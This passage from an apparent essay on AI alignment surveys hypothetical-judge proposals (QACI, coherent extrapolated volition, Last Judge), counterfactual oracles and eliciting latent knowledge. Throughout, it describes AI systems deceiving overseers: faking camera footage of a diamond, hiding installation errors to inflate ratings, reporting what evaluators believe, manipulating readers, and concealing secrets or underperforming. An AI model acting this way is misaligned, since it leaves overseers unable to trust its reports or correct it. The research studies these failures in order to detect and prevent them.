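| Independent 1 per cent errors that nobody can reverse | 61% | 0.7% |
| Independent 1 per cent errors, and someone reverses nine in ten of them at once | 95% | 61% |
| Independent 1 per cent errors, and a chain that has gone wrong has a 10 per cent chance of recovering at each later handover | 91% | 91% |
| One shared flaw with a 1 per cent chance of existing | 99% | 99% |

The last row makes shared errors look better than they are, because the table follows only one chain. Suppose 101 people each start a chain of 50, and the final judges decide by majority. If errors are independent, there is about a 98 per cent chance that most of the final judges are sound, although each has only a 61 per cent chance of being sound. If the chains all go wrong together, the majority is no more reliable than a single judge. Jacob Pfau, who works on ways for people to oversee AI, makes a similar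 point about using AI to do alignment research. He argues that human science can be trusted because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise each other, whereas closely related models may all make the same mistake. The 101 chains would have this weakness if they all relied on one AI's predictions.

Being able to reverse a handover helps more than the table's modest rates might suggest. If a chain can always recover, the chance of having a sound judge settles at a fixed level instead of continuing to fall as the chain grows. But it is hard to find someone to do the reversing, because a judge who has gone wrong chooses her own successor and may be quite content, like Bob after his exposure to conspiracy theories. The designers could let earlier judges take the decision back, but those judges might also cancel a good change of mind. A later recovery also cannot undo everything the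 AI did on the bad judge's instructions.

### Trusting one's future self

People already live with this risk. Someone who takes a job, moves abroad or joins a church helps decide what sort of person will make her decisions next year. Christiano and colleagues compare ordinary life to a "bucket brigade", a line of people passing water from hand to hand towards a fire. They admit that small errors could make the chain go badly wrong, but consider this risk more or less inescapable, since people's hopes of reaching good conclusions without AI depend on the same sort of chain. A careful person can also choose a delegate as carefully as she runs her life.

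The comparison is fair for people's own judgement, but an AI changes the conditions in which they use it. An AI could search through thousands of possible versions of a woman's next day to find the one she would trust most, which nobody does in ordinary life. If a few of those versions look more trustworthy than they are, picking the favourite makes her more likely to end up with one of them. Christiano and colleagues suggest she could guard against this by delegating to a range of people instead of a single favourite.

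In ordinary life, people also suffer for some of their mistakes. A firm with foolish ideas loses customers, and a man who believes he can fly gets hurt when he tries. An AI that kept people safe and handled all their competition for them would prevent much of this suffering, but it would also remove much of the pressure to give up bad ideas. People might then hold on to them for much longer.

Another difficulty, unrelated to AI, is that a person may trust the self who comes next but not the one who comes decades later. Parfit's young nobleman, who wants to give his land to the peasants, would never choose his middle-aged self to decide what happens to it. But at 25 he might trust himself at 26, who has the same ideals and a little more experience. If every later self does the same, the decision eventually passes to the man he was afraid of becoming, though no single handover looks like a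 mistake. The rules would let him name his wife as the next judge instead, but he would have to do so while he still cared enough about the peasants.

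## Judges who exist only in a specification

Every judge in a chain has to live through the years before she takes over, and those years can change her for the worse, as they changed Parfit's nobleman. Designers can avoid this by specifying a person and the conditions under which she thinks, then defining the AI's goal as the verdict she would reach. She never lives through those years and need not exist at all, because the AI only has to work out what she would conclude.

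An AI can win over a living judge but not a hypothetical one, because its actions can't change what her specification implies, just as they can't change the square root of two. The specification can also give her what no real judge has, such as a thousand years to think and true answers to all her factual questions. She can start from a real person's present views and correct the mistakes in them, so she seems to offer protection from manipulation without locking those views in.

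Nobody can consult a hypothetical judge, and she never issues a ruling that could show an AI has misjudged her. In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, the AI also relies on predicted verdicts, because the adjudicators directly hear only a small minority of cases. But those cases produce real rulings, which the AI can learn from and people can use to check its predictions.

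### Centuries to think

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) gave what he believed was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. He defined the goal using a mathematical model of one human brain and a simulated environment where the modelled person has powerful computers and centuries to reflect on what is good. The AI adopts whatever values that person finally decides on.

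*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares Christiano's definition to defining n as the number of primes below 2^(2^100). That definition of n picks out one number, although nobody will ever count that far. Mathematicians can still estimate n, and Christiano's definition similarly relies on an AI being able to estimate the person's conclusions.

The calculation returns a single number, which the AI tries to make as high as possible. The calculation takes no input from the AI, but the modelled person may be able to work out what the AI will do in the real world and return a score for how well things turn out. The AI's choice then affects the score because the person has predicted it correctly.

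The AI might still be able to influence the judge if he starts to model it while he is deciding what is good. It could then have reason to act in ways that push him towards standards that are easy to meet. One answer is that he should settle his values before he looks at what the AI does. That depends on his self-discipline, because the definition lets him look whenever he likes.

The designers also have to decide what to include in the model of his brain. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that these apparently technical decisions are ethical ones. Its author is less charitable when hungry, which is a reason to leave hunger out, but people's sympathy for others may depend on knowing what hunger is like. Someone also has to choose whose brain to model and how long to let it think. These choices would matter little if nearly everyone eventually reached the same conclusions, which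 the author thinks is possible but too uncertain to risk the future on.

### Whether an AI could use the definition

An AI can't simulate centuries of thought before every decision, but defenders of the 2012 definition reply that it doesn't have to. People can already guess that someone who thought carefully for centuries wouldn't want the AI to kill everyone, so an equally clever AI could too. It could also learn about the modelled person by watching living people and asking them questions. Even so, improving the estimates might use much of the world's resources, and a detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer.

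Christiano later compared this definition with the 2021 proposal in which living people choose their successors. He mainly worried that an AI capable of acquiring power might still be unable to reason about the older definition because it was so abstract. He was also somewhat worried that people in such strange circumstances might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours. The 2021 version relies on predictions that any power-seeking AI should be good at anyway.

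The newer version isn't better in every respect. A chain of judges can lead to a future that the AI considers very unlikely, and an AI can gain power without being good at predicting unlikely futures. Christiano answered that he had in mind judges very similar to the people who will really exist.

He also conceded a problem with asking people about their own world. Suppose someone in 2050 realises that the AI made a terrible mistake in 2030. If she reports it, the AI will choose a different plan and she will never exist, so she may prefer to say that everything is fine. A person reflecting in a simulated room has no such stake in the answer.

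### The same day with a different question

Leake and Persson, of the research group Orthogonal, developed the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), a proposal that replaces the centuries with a single day. Before launch, the AI sends its user a large file of random data, called the question. The user thinks for a day and sends back another file, called the answer. The rest of the AI starts running only after that. Its goal depends on what the user *would have* answered if the question file had contained something else.

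For example, the imagined file could contain a request for a good way of scoring the AI's actions. He can't work that out in a day, so he can reply with his notes and a request for another day. The next imagined user is the same man on the same morning, but he opens a file containing those notes. This can continue until one of the imagined users returns a formula that gives every possible action a score from 0 to 1.

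The reference time is the morning before launch, so the AI can't change the judge. He also never has to spend centuries alone, because however many days the process takes, he starts each day rested and knows about the others only from the notes. The notes can still carry a mistake from one day to the next, or an argument so persuasive that he copies it out again each day.

### Finding a file in a mathematical universe

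Leake and Persson want the goal to be a piece of mathematics, so it can't use words such as "user" or "computer" and leave the AI to interpret them. Their formalism contains possible universes, each with a starting state and a rule for what follows, and strings of bits. The AI's goal has to locate one man's file in there somewhere. In outline, it does so as follows:

1. The AI has two very large collections of data about its surroundings, one recorded before the question and the other between the question and the launch. The formula looks for places in each possible universe where the first collection occurs, and then for the second in the future of those places.
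2. It looks for the question file, which it knows bit by bit. The file has to come after the first collection and before the second.
3. It replaces the file with a different question of exactly the same length.
4. It follows the altered universe forward and looks for the answer.
5. It reads the answer as mathematics. The result is either a scoring of actions or instructions that repeat steps 3 to 5 with a new question.
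6. It averages the scorings from all the places where it found the data, giving more weight to the likelier ones. The AI picks an action that it expects to score well.

Finding a file takes two programs, f and g. f splits a state of the universe into a string of bits and everything else, and g recombines a string with everything else. If the string f produces is the question file, then f can be used to read the file and g to replace the question with another.

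A cheating program could simply store a copy of the question and "find" it anywhere. To exclude this, Leake and Persson require f to recover every possible replacement that g might insert. A stored copy fails because it keeps returning the original question. Many pairs still pass, so the formula gives each one a weight, which in simplified form is:

**weight = simplicity of f and g × closeness in time × average of (shared past ÷ running time)**

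The average covers all possible replacement files. "Shared past" measures how much history the altered universe has in common with the original. A program that swaps the file and also changes who won the Second World War therefore gets very little weight. Closeness in time favours the nearest copy of the file, and running time counts against programs that need long calculations.

The answer is harder to find than the question because nobody knows in advance what it will contain. The formula therefore searches for a file that begins with a signature, a long code calculated from the question and answer together. But f could be a program that invents an answer and signs it. Leake and Persson make the signature slow to calculate, so that a program that forged one would get less weight because of its running time. They don't yet have a formal way to check that no program is doing this.

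### What happens if the formula finds the wrong thing

The formula contains no definition of a person, so it will treat whatever it finds as the judge. An earlier post, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, lists several ways this could go wrong. In the mildest, a pair of programs reads the real question correctly but produces garbage once the question changes. If most pairs did this, the garbage could outweigh the real answers.

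Much worse, a hostile intelligence could set up question-answering processes that are easy to find, perhaps in the distant future. If these carried most of the weight, the AI would follow that intelligence's wishes, believing they were the user's. The sketch suggests strongly favouring processes that helped to cause the AI, which a later impostor could not have done. The preference for nearby copies in Leake and Persson's version has the same purpose.

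Limiting scores to the range from 0 to 1 also helps. Suppose the real user has 90 per cent of the weight, and would give 0.8 to repairing the town's water and 0.1 to persuading residents that it is fine. An impostor with the other 10 per cent gives persuasion 1.0 and repair 0. Repair wins with a weighted total of 0.72 to 0.19, and the impostor would need more than 41 per cent of the weight to reverse the result. Without the limit, the impostor could make persuasion win by giving it a score of 1,000.

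But the impostor can still win close contests. If the user would give 0.8 to each of two repair plans, an impostor with 1 per cent of the weight decides between them, and might choose the one that leaves it in control of the pumps. A capable AI would have a great many plans that the user considers about equally good. Leake and Persson suggest that a bargaining rule might work better than an average, because it could make it harder for one scoring function to threaten another.

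The user may also not know how to turn his opinion of an action into a number. The earlier sketch suggests asking him which of two actions he prefers, then asking again with the order reversed. If he picks the same action both times, the preference is probably real, while random noise from a badly located judge should tend to cancel out.

No computer could evaluate the full formula, so any real system would have to approximate it. The sketch's reason for hope is that even a human can make some helpful guesses about what the process would recommend. That seems right for obvious cases, such as not poisoning the town, but it is much less reassuring for a choice between two plans that look equally good.

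### What everyone would want if they knew more

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes consulting an improved version of humanity instead of one person. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* introduces the idea with the example of a friend who asks you for orange juice from the fridge. There isn't any, but there is lemonade. You bring her the lemonade because you think she would have asked for it if she had known what was in the fridge.

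Yudkowsky extrapolates a person's wishes by imagining that she has better information, has considered more arguments and understands herself better, which may include having more self-control. For example, a woman who wants to ban green shoes may believe her motives are purely generous. If she could see a printout of her emotions, she might notice a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes and change her mind.

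In Arbital's account, what is right for a person to do still depends on the result of extrapolating her mind as it is at one particular moment. A pill that made her want to kill people wouldn't make killing right, because it would create someone who wanted to do something else and leave the original extrapolation unchanged. An AI whose goal was set by that extrapolation would therefore gain nothing by giving her the pill.

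Applying the idea to everyone raises the problem of disagreement. Yudkowsky's AI acts on wishes that people's extrapolated selves would share, and holds back where they would conflict. If nearly all the residents of a town would want clean water after learning everything relevant, the AI supplies it. If they would still be bitterly divided over flooding a valley for a reservoir, it leaves the valley alone. Yudkowsky thought it should take less agreement to stop the AI from acting than to make it act.

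Some people don't want their moral views extrapolated. A question under *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* is about what should happen if many people want to freeze their moral views against further reflection because they are caught up in status games. If the AI followed that wish, it would lock in views they might hold mainly to impress their friends, but if it ignored the wish, it would overrule them at the first step.

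### Bad arguments and too much time

Unlimited time gives a judge more opportunity to find the truth, and also more opportunity to come across something that misleads her. Suppose that one argument in a million is wrong but irresistible. Someone who considers a thousand arguments in her life has a 0.1 per cent chance of meeting one. If she considers ten million, she is almost certain to. (These numbers are invented.)

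Arbital notes that not everything that changes a person's mind is a good argument. Its extreme example is a pattern of rotating spirals that takes control of anyone who looks at it. It therefore proposes to count only arguments that meet conditions the person would endorse. This works well for the spirals, which nobody thinks of as arguments, but it is harder to apply to brilliant reasoning with a subtle mistake, because spotting the mistake may take the judgement that the reflection was supposed to produce.

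Long isolation could also slowly drive someone mad, or make him certain of something he would have found absurd on the first day. He could guard against this by running many copies of himself that start afresh and check each other's work. Christiano's approach lets reflection continue until there is good reason to think it has converged. But convergence only shows that his views have stopped changing, which could also happen if he had gone mad.

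Philosophers debated similar problems well before anyone applied them to AI. According to full-information theories of value, what is good for a person is what she would want for herself if she knew everything relevant. Arbital lists the ideal-advisor theories of John Harsanyi and Peter Railton among the closest predecessors of extrapolated volition.

David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), asks how anyone could get all this information. To compare two lives properly, a person may need to know what each is like from the inside, but some lives feel as they do only because the person living them doesn't know the alternatives. A woman who has only known a small religious community experiences it differently than she would if she remembered ten other lives. If she tried the lives one after another, her memories of the earlier ones would distort her experience of the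 later ones. If she forgot each life before starting the next and got all the memories back at the end, the process might drive her insane. She might also come to see her ordinary self as we would see someone with severe brain damage, and decide that her ordinary self would be better off dead.

Connie Rosati makes a different objection in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), arguing that full information could change someone so much that her new opinions would have no authority over the person she used to be. The town's resident might reasonably ask why she should defer to a fully informed person merely because that person began as her.

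A designer can reply that an AI doesn't need a perfect theory of value, only a better judge than the available alternatives. Knowing about the lemonade doesn't make anyone unrecognisable. If the AI corrected the resident's factual mistakes and imagined her thinking for another month, she would probably recognise the result as her own opinion. This is a good reply to Sobel and Rosati, but it gives up much of the reason for inventing a judge with unlimited time. The designer must also decide how far to extrapolate someone, and *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* points out that no distance is objectively correct.

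### An extrapolated person with a veto

Some people hope that a hypothetical judge could at least provide a final check. The designers would choose a goal for the AI, and before launch an extrapolated version of one person would examine it. She could stop the launch but couldn't change the goal. If she was much wiser than the designers, she might notice a disaster they had missed.

*The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* argues that adding one doesn't make it less urgent to work out which goal is safe. The judge's veto might fail because of a bug, or reckless people who were sure of their goal might remove it. If the judge kept stopping the launch while a rival was about to release something terrible, even sensible people might decide that it was probably faulty and remove it.

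Even a veto that works as designed could approve a horrible goal. Suppose the designers intend to extrapolate a man called Steve, but they are wrong about what a human mind is, so they extrapolate something else that depends on the details of his neurons. The result is intelligent and understands exactly what has happened. It knows it didn't start out as a human, so it feels it has no business interfering with a human project and lets the launch go ahead. Steve would object if he understood the goal, but he doesn't understand it. The AI doesn't object either, because this is the goal it was given.

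The example is rather contrived, and nothing suggests that an extrapolated mind would be so shy. A more important problem is that the designers of the goal and of the veto may share a mistake. Suppose the goal has a 20 per cent chance of being bad, and the judge catches 90 per cent of bad goals. The chance of disaster is then 2 per cent. But if half the bad goals come from a mistake also made in the veto, and the judge misses all of those but still catches 90 per cent of the rest, the chance is 11 per cent.

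Requiring the extrapolated person to approve of the method that produced her is an obvious safeguard, but it could make things worse. If the method is flawed, a judge who understands the flaw will reject the method, and the requirement will exclude her in favour of one who doesn't understand it. The requirement also favours a mind that would approve of any method that produced it.

The veto is still useful, since cutting the risk from 20 to 11 per cent would be a big improvement. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* compares it to a seatbelt, which helps a sensible driver but endangers one who thinks it makes crashes harmless. In the same invented example, designers who could have cut the risk to 8 per cent by studying the goal for longer would be worse off relying on the veto instead.

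### A hypothetical that sometimes happens

Designers could avoid some of these problems by choosing a hypothetical situation that occasionally becomes real. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, do this for an oracle, an AI that can only answer questions. Such an AI could still manipulate people through its answers, for instance by talking them into releasing it. In their design, a random process occasionally hides the answer from everyone, which they call an erasure. An automatic system then waits to see what really happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before anyone reads its answer. The reward is:

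**R = I_E × S(F, o)**

I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity the oracle must predict, and o is its answer. S is a scoring rule, such as −(F − o)², that gives the highest expected score to an honest estimate. The oracle therefore does best by answering with the value it expects F to have if nobody reads the answer. Manipulating readers cannot increase its reward, because the reward is zero whenever anyone reads the answer.

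Armstrong and O'Rourke tested a small neural network as an oracle that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people could see the prediction, a company made 70 per cent of the profit it would otherwise have made, plus 60 per cent of the predicted profit. A company that would have made 6 if nobody saw the prediction therefore made 7.8 if people saw a prediction of 6. The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly when nobody saw its predictions, but its error when people saw them never went away. An oracle rewarded for accuracy when people saw its predictions would have predicted 10.5 for this company, because seeing that prediction would have led the company to make 10.5.

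The design could also be used to predict people's verdicts. If the oracle were asked how the resident will rate her water next year, it would estimate the rating she would give if she had never read its answer, so flattering her wouldn't make its prediction more accurate. But the design wouldn't protect her from the plan itself. If the town's plan would persuade her that unsafe water is fine, the oracle would correctly predict a perfect score.

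The oracle would also need real outcomes to learn from. Armstrong and O'Rourke use the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if doctors try the treatment whenever an erasure happens. Comparing several plans for the water this way would mean being prepared to carry out each of them, including the bad ones. Erasures also have to be rare if people are to read most of the answers. If one answer in a hundred is erased, the oracle needs a million questions to get 10,000 outcomes to learn from.

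The protection can fail when there is more than one oracle. Suppose an erasure hides an answer, and the users put the same question to a second oracle. The first oracle can foresee this, so it predicts a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking the question again. Stopping a rival company from asking its own oracle would be much harder, and the two systems could then learn from each other's influence on the world.

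Long answers could also let a hostile AI manipulate readers through the oracle. Suppose people ask for the text of a report that researchers will publish next year. The oracle predicts the report as it would appear in an imagined world where nobody reads the prediction. In that world, someone might build a hostile AI before the report is published. The AI could write the report itself and word it to manipulate readers in the real world, if it was willing to put effort into influencing a world other than its own. The oracle would then pass on the message just by predicting accurately. Very short answers would leave less room for this.

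The reward isn't essential to the design. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, found that a system that only predicts the next item in a sequence could use the same counterfactual. But *Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns that the safety of any such oracle depends on which counterfactual the designers choose and how the model represents it internally. Some counterfactuals would be safer than the ones people have an idea how to implement.

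## What the judge is shown

An AI cannot change a judge fixed last January or one who exists only in a specification, but either judge needs an account of what a plan would lead to before scoring it. If that account is false or leaves out a crucial fact, the judge may approve a terrible plan by reasoning that would be sound if the account were accurate and complete.

An AI that raises its score this way is tampering with the evidence. Fake won this way in the town with unsafe water. Hibbard's design, which uses an interactive display of the future, carries the same danger.

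### The diamond that isn't there

In Christiano and colleagues' report, an imaginary diamond sits in a vault full of sensors and machinery that no person could operate well. The AI that runs the vault searches for actions whose predicted camera footage people would rate highly. People can follow only the simplest sequences of actions. A more complicated sequence might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The footage would look exactly as it should, so people would give the plan the highest rating.

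More cameras would help for a while, but a capable enough AI might find a plan that fools all of them. The owners would also be buying more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the AI meant to guard it.

The AI's predictive model is a more promising place to look for the truth. If the AI correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond even though the pedestal is empty, the model must somehow represent the tampering, because otherwise it would have predicted footage of an empty pedestal. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of getting this information out of the model "eliciting latent knowledge". If the AI honestly answered "no" to the question "Is the diamond still in the room?", the judge could reject the plan even if nobody could follow how the theft worked.

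### What an earlier judge can and can't prevent

Christiano and colleagues limit the task to plain questions, such as whether the diamond is in the room, which anyone who could see the room could answer. They call this narrow elicitation. The AI doesn't have to explain ideas that people lack, or say whether an influence on someone is good.

An example with tiny machines in a man's brain illustrates the limits. Suppose someone asks him for a random number and he says seven because the machines nudged a neuron. An AI that attributed his answer to chance would pass the test, since people have no better explanation of why anyone says seven. But if the machines had replaced his memory and made him say that Paris is the capital of France, a report that he had learned this at school would be plainly false.

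Machines that can adjust a neuron could also slowly change what the man values, and an AI that passed the narrow test might never mention it. The same is true of the paperclip advertisement. Narrow elicitation addresses only false evidence, so this subtler manipulation requires other remedies, such as taking the verdict from a judge whom the outcome has not affected.

Fixing the reference time means an AI gains nothing by persuading the judge later. But a picture placed in front of a camera would fool the judge at the reference time as easily as it would fool her later, so designers still need honest answers about what each plan would do.

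### Two ways to answer a question

The obvious way to get answers is to train the AI to give them. Designers attach a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictive model's internal calculations and answers questions in ordinary language. They train it on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and the people who label the answers can easily spot any tampering. They hope it will still answer honestly in cases people can't follow.

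Two quite different reporters would do well in this training:

- A **direct translator** finds what the predictive model represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- A **human simulator** works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the list of actions, and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | What people would say |
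|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy thief takes it | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A clever thief takes it and covers the lens with a picture | Diamond | No | Yes | Yes |

Both reporters are right in every easy case, as in the first two rows. Training changes a reporter only when its answers differ from the labels, so another million easy cases would not favour either one. The reporters would give different answers in the third row, but people would label it wrongly.

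Mistakes in the training data make the problem worse. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that people label 10,000 cases and get 20 of them wrong in a predictable way. The direct translator matches 9,980 of the labels, while the human simulator copies the mistakes and matches all 10,000, so training would favour the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising an answer only when people are confident that another answer is better, and training a second AI to point out how the people might be wrong. They consider mistakes in the data the easier part of the problem.

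### Can better labels separate them?

Christiano and colleagues test ideas in a game where a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for a situation where it would fail. One proposal is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who checks only 12, 17 and 90 will be fooled. A reporter that imitates this observer will now get the answer wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

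The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a more careful person who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter passes the new test, but it would still miss an attack based on physics that nobody knows.

The builder could then use AI to teach people the missing physics. But training a neural network may be a much more efficient way to acquire some kinds of knowledge than science. A network might predict how proteins fold long before anyone could explain why they fold that way. A reporter that imitates the best-informed people would then pass every test those people could set, but it would fail as soon as the AI used knowledge they lacked.

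These counterexamples show that a method could fail, not that it would fail on the AI systems people build. That is enough to reject the method because Christiano and colleagues want one that works in the worst case. They accept that a network might learn direct translation simply because it is the most natural way to answer. Relying on that possibility might be reasonable when only a diamond is at stake, but it is a poor basis for handing over control of a town.

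### Matching human concepts to the AI's

A direct translator needs something like a dictionary between the AI's concepts and ours. A person might think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a thief's bag or abroad, while the model stores what is at every point in space. The translator can search all the points for the diamond and work out which of those places it is in.

The dictionary gets longer as the AI's picture becomes less like ours, for example if the AI thinks in molecules, then atoms, then fields. Christiano and colleagues worry most about a model whose picture is a mess with no parts that a person would recognise, rather than a finer or coarser version of ours. They call the problem of matching the two pictures ontology identification. An ontology is the set of things that a model treats as existing.

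A question can have a clear answer even if the AI has no matching concept. A model that represents only constantly changing fields has no concept of a chair. But if someone asks whether this is the chair she sat on a minute ago, the answer depends on why it looks the same. It should be yes if nobody has touched the chair and no if someone has swapped it for a lookalike.

People's concepts may also be wrong. Suppose they believe bad air, or miasma, causes flu, and ten guests fall ill after a party. "Miasma" is about the best answer people can give in their language if the guests caught a virus, but it is false if someone poisoned the guests.

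Since labels can't separate the two reporters, designers could try to favour the direct translator by adding a regulariser, a training penalty for some feature that only the human simulator should have. For instance, they could penalise complexity, because the human simulator contains a model of how a person thinks and so should be more complicated than the direct translator. But if the predictive model were large and strange enough, the direct translator would be more complicated than a model of a person.

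Designers could instead penalise reporters for relying on the last steps of the prediction. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictive model has predicted that the diamond is gone, whereas the human simulator should have to wait until the model has predicted the footage. The breaker's counterexample is a careful thief who tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. The model can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe before it predicts whether he takes it, so a bad reporter can answer "safe" early and avoid the penalty.

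Some ideas held up better, including penalties on computing time combined with checks that answers are consistent across many situations. In December 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 per cent.

### Feedback from people who see only part

The same fault can appear in ordinary training from human feedback, without a reporter or a vault. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied a person who rates an AI's behaviour but sees only part of what happened. She forms a belief about the rest and rates accordingly. If G is the true value of what happened, training teaches the AI to maximise something else:

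**G_obs = the value of G that the person expects, given what she saw**

Lang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. To use invented numbers, suppose a failed installation is worth −10 and an untouched system 0. When the user sees no messages, she thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the assistant left the system alone and a 20 per cent chance that it hid a failure, so she scores the result −2. By hiding the error, the assistant raises the score of a failure from −10 to −2. They call this deceptive inflation.

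An assistant that sensibly left the system alone also gets −2, although it deserves 0. If it could prove this with a long log that wasted 1 point's worth of the user's time, its rating would rise to −1, so it would have a reason to produce the log. The paper calls it overjustification when an assistant makes the actual result worse in order to look better. The paper proves that if what the person sees depends only on what happened, with no chance involved, and training on such ratings leads to worse behaviour than the best available, then that behaviour shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

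The person in this model has fixed values and no moods, so the failure does not come from changing the judge. The model also leaves out AI systems that write their own reports, and including them should make the failure worse.

If the designers know how the person interprets what she sees, they can correct for it, and sometimes they can recover her values completely. But if two outcomes always look alike to her, her ratings may give the designers only a blend of the two outcomes' values. Lang and colleagues show that the remaining ambiguity can be large enough for the AI to do arbitrarily badly.

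### The 2026 impossibility theorem

Even perfect feedback can't guarantee honesty, according to a theorem by Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent the world as a network of variables joined by cause and effect, and define the main ideas as follows:

- A variable is **observable** to someone if she has direct access to it when she decides, and **latent** otherwise. The planet Neptune was latent for the astronomers who inferred it from the orbit of Uranus, until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846.
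- An answer is **truthful** if it matches the world.
- An answer is **honest** if it is the one that the agent itself considers most likely. A referee who trusts a mistaken linesman gives an honest answer that isn't truthful.
- An agent is **robustly capable** on a set of conditions if it does as well as possible by its objective in all of them.
- An **evaluation simulator** gives whatever answer the evaluator would believe. It is the human simulator again, except that the evaluator need not be human.

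In symbols, an answer y about a variable Y is honest if, by the agent's own probabilities,

**P(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ P(Y = y′ | what the agent observes), for every other value y′**

Developers usually can't see an agent's beliefs, so they can't reward honesty directly. They can instead reward truth where they can check it. Friedl and colleagues prove that this is a good substitute for a sufficiently capable agent with enough information, because its best guesses will be correct, so its honest answers will be true.

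The difficulty comes from variables that the evaluator can't observe. The first of two negative results applies when the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict. Suppose the agent assigns a 95 per cent probability to the diamond being gone, but 90 per cent to the evaluator believing it is there. Since the reward depends on matching the evaluator, answering "there" has an expected reward of 0.9 and answering "gone" only 0.1. Every robustly capable agent will therefore be an evaluation simulator, which reports what it expects the evaluator to believe.

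The second result, the impossibility theorem, assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. The proof compares two objectives, one that rewards true answers and one that rewards answers the evaluator believes. The same answers score best under both objectives in training, because the evaluator is always right there. An agent that pursues the second objective does perfectly in training, then gives false answers wherever the evaluator would be wrong. A training method that selects agents only by how well they do in training may produce this agent, so it can't guarantee an honest one.

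The result depends almost entirely on the assumption of indifference. If a method can select any agent with perfect marks, it clearly might select a bad one, and the theorem doesn't establish how likely that is. Real training methods may favour some kinds of solution over others, and regularisers are designed to do so. The theorem does rule out a guarantee based on good feedback alone, so anyone who expects an honest AI needs some further reason to think that training will produce one rather than the simulator.

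The theorem assumes that developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables. This makes the developers' task easier than it would be in practice, because it removes the problem of matching concepts. The theorem also covers only questions about the value of a variable, not, for instance, questions about what causes what.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes to train a language model on feedback of varying quality and to tell it each time how good the oversight is. Once the model is deployed, the developers would ask for the behaviour that an ideal evaluator would reward. This might draw out what the model has learned about better judges. But no ideal evaluator gives feedback in training, so the model has to extrapolate, and a dishonest extrapolation could fit the training data just as well as an honest one.

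Friedl and colleagues do not rule out methods that use a model's internals as well as its behaviour, and they suggest feedback based on such methods as future work.

### Experiments on what models know but don't say

Researchers can test such methods by giving a model a secret and trying to extract it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One gave advice that fitted the user's gender, another followed an encoded instruction, and the third gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. A smaller model acted as the auditor and tried to guess the secret.

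In the most effective techniques, which didn't look inside the model, the researchers wrote the start of its reply, such as "My secret is:", and let it continue, or had it write the user's side of the conversation. When the auditor asked for the secret directly, these techniques led to success rates above 90 per cent for the gender (where a blind guess would be right half the time) and the encoded instruction. Hardly anything worked for the secret word, which training had strongly suppressed, although asking for it in another language helped.

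Methods that read the model's internal calculations also helped the auditor, but less. A model may not need to call up the secret to refuse a direct question, which would leave these methods nothing to read. They had looked much better for the secret word in an earlier draft, because Cywiński and colleagues had trained that model on too narrow a set of conversations, which left unrealistically clear traces. The researchers corrected this by mixing in unrelated conversations. They also caution that their secrets came from a single round of training and might be easier to find than secrets that arise on their own.

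Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted a police technique in which a suspect hears the true detail of a crime among plausible false ones, and the examiner looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. The method gives a model a multiple-choice question and records its activations, the numbers inside the network, at the last word of each option. Using questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything, it calculates a direction:

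**w = the average of (activations for the right option − mean activations for the wrong options)**

On a new question, the option whose activations score highest along w counts as the one the model recognises.

Dingeto's method can help to distinguish a model that withholds an answer from one that has lost it. Dingeto told eight models to give wrong answers. On questions they could otherwise answer correctly, the method identified the right answer with an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, where guessing would give 0.25. On questions they couldn't answer, its accuracy was only 0.28 to 0.40. The method also worked on a model trained to underperform, with an accuracy of 0.85, but this fell to 0.63 for a version that imitated a weaker model more naturally. After developers trained a model to remove knowledge, accuracy dropped to about the level for questions the model had never been able to answer.

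The direction also seems to influence the model's choices. Adding it to the activations for a wrong option made one model pick that option 19 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for random directions.

Catching concealment without an answer key is harder. Dingeto built an alarm that compares the option a model recognises with the one it gives. Across three models, a randomly chosen concealed answer scored higher than a randomly chosen case of real ignorance between 72 and 89 per cent of the time. On one model, a test based only on outward behaviour did slightly better. The alarm also needs a copy of the model from before it learned to conceal, and no such copy would exist for a guard that learned to conceal during its original training.

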